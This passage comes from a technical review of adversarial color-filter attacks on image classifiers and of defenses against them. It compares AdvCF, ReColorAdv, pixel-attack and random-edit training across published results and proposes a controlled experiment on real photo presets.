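The same table shows that AdvCF training gave no protection against pixel attacks. Accuracy under I-FGSM was 5.5 percent, slightly lower than the undefended network's 7.8 percent. The difference probably means little, because the I-FGSM attack seems to have been weak. A pixel attack with the same cap and 300 steps reduced the accuracy of Laidlaw and Feizi's undefended network to 0.0 percent. A stronger attack would probably bring both the AdvCF-trained network and its undefended counterpart close to zero.

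Unsurprisingly, the protection doesn't carry over. AdvCF changes the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image with 192 parameters, and it changes all equal values in a channel the same way. It can't make one pixel of a gray wall slightly lighter and an equally gray neighbor slightly darker, so the network isn't trained to ignore such noise.

Pixel training protects against AdvCF a little better than AdvCF training protects against pixel attacks, raising accuracy under AdvCF from 7.1 to 16.5 percent. A pixel attack can shift a whole channel by up to 8 steps, so pixel training includes some very weak recolorings, but AdvCF's changes can be fifteen times as large.

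ReColorAdv makes smaller changes, and here pixel training works surprisingly well. The next table gives the accuracy of Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Pixel attack | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% |
| Both attacks combined | 88.5% | 19.5% | 7.5% |

The network trained on pixel attacks resisted ReColorAdv better than the one trained on ReColorAdv itself. ReColorAdv is much weaker than AdvCF, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the AdvCF one. The RGB version of ReColorAdv can change a value by up to about 25 steps, three times the pixel cap, and the CIELUV version in the table allows a similar total change. Pixel training therefore seems to protect against mild recoloring but not strong recoloring.

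Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks that first convert every image to grayscale. Earlier tests of grayscale conversion used images made to fool a color network, but this attack used the grayscale network's own gradients. ReColorAdv cut that network's accuracy from 88.3 to 4.1 percent, since it can change brightness as well as color. With ReColorAdv training added, the grayscale network's accuracy under attack was 38.9 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for the color version.

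In ColorFool's defense experiment, Shamsabadi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on pixel attacks rather than recolored images, with a loss that pushes the classes further apart. ColorFool's success rate was 99.4 percent on the ordinary network and 99.9 percent on the defended one. The success rate of the 2018 hue-and-saturation shift rose from 86.7 to 96.6 percent. These results agree with the AdvCF cross-test, but the experiment didn't test whether training on ColorFool's own images would help.

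### Reliance on average color

Pixel training may make a network depend more on color. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, replaced each test image with a square of its average color. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10 percent of the time, a standard network labeled 8.0 percent of the squares correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labeled between 15.6 and 17.6 percent correctly. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.26 percent and the adversarially trained versions scored at most 0.43 percent.

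A likely reason is that a pixel attack can hardly change the average color. The strongest attack used to train these CIFAR-10 networks had a Euclidean limit of 2, which can shift every color value by only about 9 steps. The average color therefore remains a fairly reliable clue during pixel training, unlike fine texture. A tone curve, however, can change the average color drastically. Carletti and colleagues instead propose that adversarial training reduces a network's effective capacity and makes it rely on simple features. Both explanations could be true.

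They also drew colored borders around the images. A border five pixels wide covers less than 9 percent of an ImageNet photo, yet it reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks more than twice as much as that of the standard ones. This is weaker evidence about color because a border also adds four strong edges. But the drop in accuracy varied more between border colors for the adversarially trained networks, so color played some part. Kihara and colleagues' hue rotations, which add no edges, also suggest that color matters.

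None of these networks was trained on color attacks. AdvCF training would probably weaken the reliance on average color, and testing on the plain squares would be an easy way to check.

### Training against several attacks at once

If each kind of training covers one kind of attack, the obvious answer is to train on both. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, argue that the two goals partly conflict. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small pixel attack raises the loss in proportion to the length of $g$, while a small color attack can use only the part of $g$ that lies along the color directions, $V$. To tell the classes apart, the network must also react by at least some amount $C$ along a useful direction $u$. In the Euclidean case, the shortest gradients that meet this requirement have lengths

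$$\|g\|=\frac{C}{\|u\|}\;\;\text{(no other condition)},\qquad \|g\|=\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u,V)}\;\;\text{(no reaction to color)}$$

where $\mathrm{dist}(u,V)$ is the length of the part of $u$ that has nothing to do with color. Suppose there are just two directions, the first of which is color, with $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $C=1$. The shortest suitable gradient is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1. A network that ignores color must have 0 in the first position, so it needs $(0,\,1.25)$ to react as strongly along $u$. It is then 25 percent more sensitive to pixel attacks.

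The argument shows that a conflict exists but not how large it is in a real network. It covers only very small changes and assumes that the network ignores color completely. Pixel training could still help against ReColorAdv, because shortening the whole gradient usually shortens its color part too.

Xie and colleagues then trained networks on two pixel attacks and five color attacks, including ACE, ReColorAdv and the 2018 shift. Pixel attacks mostly alter fine detail, while ACE alters broad areas. In their own method, TaFD, a small classifier uses this difference to predict the kind of attack and sends the image to a matching branch of the network. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

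| Method | Unaltered | L-infinity attack | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the losses of all attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

RAMP, a method for combining several pixel bounds, provides almost no protection against ACE. TaFD better balances protection against ACE and the L-infinity attack, but its accuracy under the latter is still only about half of RAMP's. On a smaller version of ImageNet, TaFD with the same architecture reached 5.8 percent accuracy under ACE, compared with 12.1 percent for simple averaging.

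*StyleAT* (2026) found less of a conflict in face recognition. It trains on faces with visible, meaningful edits and small pixel attacks added on top. Adding the pixel attacks did not reduce robustness to edits that contain no hidden pixel noise. The edits change more than color, so the result doesn't refute the argument about tone curves, but it suggests that the conflict can be small in practice.

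### Signs of a false success

Hu and Shi report the best result in this literature, but it is also the least convincing. They trained a ResNet-50 on their photos with colored films and report more than 95 percent accuracy on film images. An ordinary ResNet-50 had classified about 86 percent of the same photos correctly without any film. A film removes information from a photo, so it is hard to see how the trained network could do so much better unless its training data included the test photos.

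Hu and Shi don't describe how they separated training images from test images. If they randomly set aside a fifth of the 1.35 million film images for testing, about 21 or 22 of each photo's 27 color versions would end up in the training set. Practically every test image would then show a photo that the network had already been trained on with its label. A proper split has to keep all 27 versions of a photo in the same set.

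Even with a proper split, training on 27 fixed films of a single strength would not be a worst-case search. Hu and Shi also do not report rerunning their original attack on the trained network. A convincing test would repeat the genetic search against that network, using unseen photos and stronger films.

Testing with too few attack steps can also make a network look more robust than it is. Laidlaw and Feizi trained with 100-step attacks and tested with both 100 and 300 steps. For the network trained on ReColorAdv, the 300-step attack lowered accuracy under ReColorAdv from 50.2 to 45.8 percent. For the network trained on the combined attack, accuracy under pixel attacks fell from 21.4 to 7.5 percent, so most of the apparent protection disappeared. A tester should keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling.

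In the TaFD tests, Xie and colleagues used a stronger, 100-step version of the pixel attacks but ran the color attacks for the same 10 steps as in training. The original ACE ran for up to 500 steps. The color columns therefore probably overstate the robustness of every method in the comparison, and the ranking could change under a longer attack.

TaFD also needs a test without gradients, because its choice of branch is an abrupt switch that gradients can't pass through. Xie and colleagues replaced the switch with a smooth approximation when attacking it, and they also tried attacks that mislead the small classifier. These attacks did not lower accuracy further, but they combined two goals that can interfere with each other, so their failure is limited evidence of robustness. If a random search such as ColorFool did better than the gradient attack, that would show that the gradients are misleading.

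The AdvCF experiment avoids the worst of these problems, because Zhao and colleagues made new images to attack the trained network and tested on photos outside the training set. But they report no results with more than 50 steps or random starting curves, or for the trained network under cAdv, ReColorAdv or ColorFool. The 54.0 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit for tone curves within the stated settings, and the network's resistance to other kinds of recoloring is unknown.

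## Testing whether the training carries over to real photo edits

AdvCF training makes a network more accurate on the tone curves that the attack finds. But someone who runs a photo archive needs to know whether a model trained on worst-case filters classifies ordinarily edited photos better than the same model trained on clean photos or on random edits. Random edits are the harder baseline to beat because they take almost no compute, unlike a worst-case search. Zhao and colleagues left the question for future work, and no published study appears to have tested it directly since. The closest studies use other edits, other training methods or other tasks.

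### How much accuracy there is to gain

Zhao and colleagues tested a classifier on photos edited with two imitation Instagram styles. It labeled 95.1 percent of the original photos correctly, compared with 86.2 percent in the Nashville style and 87.8 percent in the Toaster style. Adversarial curves steered toward the same two styles lowered its accuracy to 8.7 and 8.5 percent. Perfect protection against the ordinary styles would therefore restore only 8.9 and 7.3 points, about a tenth of the drop the attacks caused.

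A drop in accuracy on unedited photos could easily cancel a gain this small. On CIFAR-10, AdvCF training lowered that accuracy by 8.4 points. If it did the same here, and the two styles didn't lower the trained network's accuracy any further, the network would score 86.7 percent on every version, half a point better than the ordinary network on Nashville and about a point worse on Toaster.

Other filters leave more room for improvement. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, applied 20 common Instagram filters to every ImageNet photo. A ResNet-50's average accuracy fell from 76.1 to 67.2 percent. It averaged 62.4 percent on the ten most harmful filters, which implies about 72.0 percent on the other ten. The 1977 filter, which barely changes the colors, lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while Gotham lowered it by 21 and Toaster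 by 29.

The Toaster filter lowered accuracy by 29 points in one study and 7 in the other. The photos differed, and the networks probably did too. The filters may also have differed, since Zhao and colleagues used a plugin for the free photo editor GIMP that imitates Instagram's effects. A preset's name doesn't fully specify an edit, so anyone testing on presets should publish the code or the edited photos.

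### Which edits the tone curves contain

If the filter space contains an edit, worst-case training has at least had the chance to prepare the network for it. One can check this by hand for simple edits. A gamma adjustment raises every color value to a fixed power, and a gamma of 0.8 brightens the picture. With four segments, the curve has to pass through these points:

$$0.25^{0.8}\approx0.330,\qquad 0.5^{0.8}\approx0.574,\qquad 0.75^{0.8}\approx0.794,\qquad 1^{0.8}=1$$

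The filter therefore needs weights of about 0.330, 0.244, 0.220 and 0.206, the amounts by which the segments must rise. AdvCF requires each weight to be at least 0.25, but multiplying all four by 1.22 brings them above that minimum without changing the curve. The largest weight is only 1.6 times the smallest, whereas the CIFAR-10 training allowed a factor of up to 8.

Four straight segments match the gamma curve only at the corners. At an input of 0.1, the filter gives 0.132 instead of 0.158, a difference of about 7 steps out of 255. A filter with 64 segments matches the curve much more closely, but its darkest segment has to be 2.9 times as steep as its brightest. Within the CIFAR-10 training limits, the 64-segment filter can match gammas from about 0.62 to 1.42 at every corner. Stronger gamma corrections exceed the limits mainly in the darkest tones, so the filter can still come fairly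 close to them.

| Edit | In the filter space? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate gamma change | Yes | Each channel follows a rising curve from 0 to 1 |
| Gentle S-shaped contrast curve | Yes | Same |
| Warmer midtones, with black and white unchanged | Yes | Red and blue can have different curves |
| Raised blacks, as in faded prints | No | 0 has to stay 0 |
| Saturation change, hue rotation, grayscale | No | The new red value depends on green and blue |
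| Vignette (darkened corners) | No | The change depends on position |
| Retouching of one face or object | No | Same |

Changing the saturation is the clearest example of an edit that a separate curve for each channel can't reproduce. Halving the saturation by blending each pixel with its own gray value lowers the red value of a red pixel (200, 40, 40) from 200 to 144, but leaves the red value of a light gray pixel (200, 200, 200) at 200. A curve for the red channel can't do both, because it maps every input of 200 to the same output.

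Real presets often include such edits. Of the filters Wu and colleagues used, Amaro brightens the center of the photo and adds a vignette, while Gotham and Willow discard color. Some attacks already cover local changes, such as the one in *RetouchUAA* (2023), which retouches different areas of a photo separately.

The training could still improve accuracy on edits outside the space. A network trained on extreme tone curves may learn to rely less on color in general, which would help with Gotham. That is a guess, and the training could instead lower accuracy on these edits, because adversarial training against one kind of change can make a network worse at handling another.

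### What worst-case training can guarantee

There is a mathematical reason to expect some protection within the filter space. For any photo, the average loss over a set of edits can't exceed the loss on the worst of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\alpha}\big[L(w,c_\phi(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\phi\in\Phi}L(w,c_\phi(x),y)$$

Here $w$ is the network's weights, $c_\phi(x)$ is the photo after an edit with settings $\phi$, $\alpha$ describes how often people use each setting, and $\Phi$ is the range of settings the attack searches, which must include all the settings people use.

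Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, proved this for an idealized version of their method. They assumed that the training range covers every change later made to the classifier's inputs, that none of these changes alters the true label, and that some choice of weights labels everything correctly. With a perfect search and enough data, the average error on those changes then shrinks to zero.

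The AdvCF-trained CIFAR-10 network was far from that ideal. It labeled 54.0 percent of attacked photos correctly, so even a perfect search would have guaranteed at most 54 percent accuracy on edits within the limits. This figure is a poor guide to accuracy on typical edits, on which ordinary networks do far better. The guarantee becomes useful only when worst-case accuracy rises above an ordinary network's accuracy on typical edits.

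A network can also do well on corruptions that its training method reproduces poorly. Calian and colleagues checked how closely their method could reproduce 15 standard image corruptions, and brightness was one of the two it reproduced poorly. Yet their trained network misclassified only 7.0 percent of brightened CIFAR-10 photos, compared with 6.6 percent of clean ones, because brightness changes are easy for most networks.

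### Training on the presets themselves

A tester who knows which presets people use can train on them directly. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on filtered copies of the ImageNet training photos. This raised its average accuracy on filtered photos from 67.2 to 74.5 percent, recovering about four fifths of the accuracy lost to the filters. When they used a tenth of the photos and applied one random filter to each, which amounts to a two-hundredth of the filtered data, the network reached 72.5 percent.

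Worst-case training has to be measured against this method, which takes little compute. But the same 20 filters were used in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how well the network would handle new filters. The main results for the fine-tuned networks also cover only filtered photos, so it's unclear how much accuracy fine-tuning loses on unedited ones.

Fine-tuning may lower accuracy on classes left out of the training. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on half of the ImageNet classes, accuracy on filtered photos of the other half dropped from 67.6 to 60.0 percent. Their method instead keeps the original weights and trains a small added module that rescales the network's internal features to undo the filter. It reached 71.4 percent on the classes it hadn't trained on.

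Another option is to remove the filter before classifying the photo, and *CAIR* (2022) describes a small network for this. But when Wu and colleagues used a general style-transfer network to make filtered photos look unfiltered, the classifier's accuracy fell to 35.5 percent, about half its accuracy on the filtered photos. They suspected that the generator added flaws of its own. A network built for filter removal may do better.

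### Random edits against worst-case edits

The experiment closest to the AdvCF question predates AdvCF. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) compared training on clean photos, photos with random edits and photos with harmful edits. The edits were ordinary adjustments from Pillow, a Python image library, including brightness, contrast, color saturation, sharpness and separate changes to red, green and blue.

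They searched for the sequence of five adjustments that lowered accuracy the most when applied to 2,000 training photos at once. They added this sequence to a list, then trained the network for five epochs on photos edited with sequences from the list. They ran 100 rounds of searching and training in all. In one version they searched at random, and in another they used a genetic algorithm. The table gives accuracies for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with one column for each kind of training.

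| Test photos | Clean photos | Random edits | Harmful edits, random search | Harmful edits, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Worst sequence from random search | 72.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Worst sequence from genetic search | 56.5% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| STL, a different photo collection | 46.6% | 50.3% | 52.6% | 53.4% |

Training on harmful edits gave the best results in every row, with no loss on unedited photos. But training on random edits achieved most of the improvement, recovering about 30 of the 35 points that the best method did under the genetic search. In a second experiment, where models labeled every pixel of street scenes, random edits reached 81.1 percent under the same search and harmful edits reached 82.2 to 82.4 percent.

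Unequal training time may explain part of the remaining advantage. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on clean photos or random edits ran for 200 epochs, while the other two needed 500 just to complete their 100 rounds. The edited photos in the test all came from searches for the worst sequence, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy on a typical edit, such as slightly higher contrast. This training is also gentler than AdvCF's, because each sequence had to work on thousands of photos, whereas AdvCF finds separate curves for every photo. That may be why this training didn't reduce accuracy on unedited photos.

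Calian and colleagues searched for small changes to the weights of image-transforming networks, such as one that sharpens low-resolution pictures, that would make the output fool the classifier. Many of the resulting images had shifted colors. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on images made with randomly altered weights misclassified 28.4 percent of corrupted photos, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Training on images found with ten search steps reduced the error to 15.5 percent. The error fell from 28.2 to 14.9 percent for reduced contrast and from 10.5 to 7.0 percent for brightness.

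Random changes to a network's weights may be a weak baseline, much as random tone curves with 64 segments hardly change a photo's color, so the apparent clear win for worst-case changes needs a stronger comparison. AugMix, an established method that mixes chains of simple random image operations, had an average error of 12.3 percent and needed no search. Combining AugMix with the worst-case method lowered the error to 9.4 percent. This suggests comparing AdvCF with well-chosen random edits and also testing the two together.

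Most of the 15 corruptions are also unlike photo edits. They include noise, blur, snow and compression, so an average over them is a poor measure of robustness to color changes.

#### A test with real changes in lighting

Only one of these studies used real color changes to compare training on clean, random, worst-case and real examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, used photos of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 kinds of lighting. They trained a network on pairs of these photos to relight a scene according to a list of numbers. They could draw these numbers at random or search for the values that caused the most errors. The task was to label the material shown in each part of a picture.

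| Training photos | Accuracy under real lighting changes | Accuracy under the worst generated lighting |
|---|---|---|
| One lighting angle | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Real photos in varied lighting | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random generated lighting | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst-case generated lighting | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Worst-case training was much better under attack, but on real lighting it was only 0.2 points ahead of random training, and training on real examples beat both. When Wong and Kolter repeated the experiment with image corruptions on CIFAR-10, random and worst-case training again scored nearly the same on ordinary corrupted photos, at 90.5 and 90.3 percent. This time both beat training directly on the corrupted photos, which scored 87.7 percent. Random training scored 43.4 percent under the strongest attack, and worst-case training scored 55.6 percent. Worst-case training was 0.3 points ahead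 on three corruptions that neither network had seen in training.

This is the best evidence against expecting a large benefit from AdvCF training on ordinary edits. It is indirect, because a relighting network learned from real examples changes images in very different ways from a tone curve with loose limits. The network mostly produces plausible scenes, so its random outputs are already good training material. A search might add more with tone curves, because random ones are not good training material.

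#### When robust training makes ordinary edits worse

A network whose accuracy drops less under an edit isn't always the more accurate one. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports ImageNet results for an ordinary network and for one trained against several kinds of attack, including color changes.

| Training | Unaltered | Hue attack | Saturation attack | Brightness attack | Contrast attack |
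|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| Against several attacks | 60.0% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 58.1% |

The robust network loses only about 2 points to the saturation, brightness and contrast attacks, but its accuracy on unaltered photos is so low that the ordinary network still beats it by more than 11 points on each. The two score about the same on hue. The robust network was also trained to resist pixel attacks, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy, since a network trained only against those attacks scored 62.4 percent on unaltered photos. A network trained only on color changes might lose less accuracy.

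Adversarial training on pixel changes alone can make a classifier much worse on edited photos. In CIFAR-10 results that Calian and colleagues list for another team's networks, an ordinary network misclassified 16.0 percent of photos with reduced contrast, while one adversarially trained against L-infinity pixel changes misclassified 47.9 percent. Better worst-case results against one kind of change are therefore no reason to assume better results on photo edits.

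### Newer models and milder edits

Simple edits only slightly reduce the accuracy of some newer models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested classifiers built on OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2, two general-purpose image models. They averaged accuracy over a range of strengths for each edit.

| Classifier and photos | Unedited | Brightness changed | Contrast changed |
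|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 68.4% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| DINO v2, ImageNet | 86.6% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| CLIP, food | 92.0% | 88.4% | 90.9% |
| DINO v2, food | 94.1% | 90.8% | 91.8% |

On ImageNet, DINO v2 loses less than a point to either edit, so no training method could gain much there. Food photos leave somewhat more room for improvement, perhaps because color helps distinguish dishes. The study doesn't include full presets, which can change a picture far more than a brightness slider.

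Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to be more stable. One term in their loss keeps the embedding of an edited photo close to that of the original, and a second keeps the embeddings of unedited photos close to their values before fine-tuning. Accuracy on unedited photos hardly changed. They edited the photos with JPEG compression at random strengths, but AdvCF's worst-case curves could replace it. Adding the second term might avoid much of the accuracy loss that AdvCF training caused on CIFAR-10.

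*On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) describes a test with gamma changes, which the filter space can include. The test compares existing models that judge whether a photo is private, so it provides no evidence on how to train them. The paper does include a useful warning that an edit can correct one answer and spoil another without changing the total score.

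### A decisive test

A direct test would start from one pretrained network and fine-tune four copies on the same labeled photos. The first copy would train only on clean photos, the second on randomly filtered ones, the third on ones with worst-case AdvCF filters, and the fourth on ones edited with real presets. Everything else, including cropping and the share of clean photos in each batch, should be the same. A fifth copy could combine random and worst-case filters, since combinations worked well for Calian and colleagues.

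The comparison is fairer if the random filters are smooth curves drawn from a few random control points, with the same limits on steepness as the worst-case filters and a similar spread of strengths. Independently drawn weights barely change the overall color, so beating them would prove little. The tester should try several values of $\epsilon$ for the worst-case filters and choose among them on a separate set of validation presets, because the best value for resisting an attack may be much too large for ordinary photos.

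Equal compute means counting every pass through the network. With a ten-step attack, one worst-case update takes about as much compute as 11 ordinary ones, so the other copies should be allowed up to 11 times as many updates. Each copy would keep the version that does best on the validation photos, so that extra training can't hurt it. Also reporting the results after equal numbers of updates would show how much of any difference comes from the longer training.

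The test edits should come from two sources, presets and people. Of 20 presets, ten could go into training the fourth copy, three into validation and seven into the final test, with near-duplicates kept in the same group. The filtered fashion photos that *CAIR* mentions might supply further presets. For the human edits, people could adjust labeled photos in ordinary software as if they were going to post them, and other people would then check that the object is still recognizable. All versions of a photo have to stay on the same side of the split between training and testing. Every preset should also appear equally often in every class, because otherwise a network could learn to associate sepia with castles, for example. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that traces of how a photo was processed can dominate what a model predicts.

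Fitting the closest tone curves to each edited photo would show whether the edit lies inside the filter space, and results for edits inside and outside that space should be reported separately. If worst-case training works because it covers the edits, the gains should be concentrated among those inside the space. Equal gains outside it would suggest that the network has learned something more general about color.

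The main result would be a table with one row for each preset, one for human edits and one for clean photos, because an average alone could hide a large gain on Toaster and small losses elsewhere. The tester should also count how many photos each edit changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

About 10,000 test photos would be enough to detect a difference of one point. If two networks disagree about which of them is right on 10 percent of the photos, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

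$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{10{,}000}}\approx0.3\text{ percentage points}$$

This covers only the choice of photos. Training also varies from run to run, so each copy needs at least three runs with different random seeds.

AdvCF training would pass if it beat training with random filters on the held-out presets and human edits by more than this uncertainty. If it loses $c$ points of accuracy on clean photos and gains $g$ points on edited ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share of edited photos exceeds $c/(c+g)$. For example, with a loss of 2 points and a gain of 4, more than a third of the photos would need to be edited.
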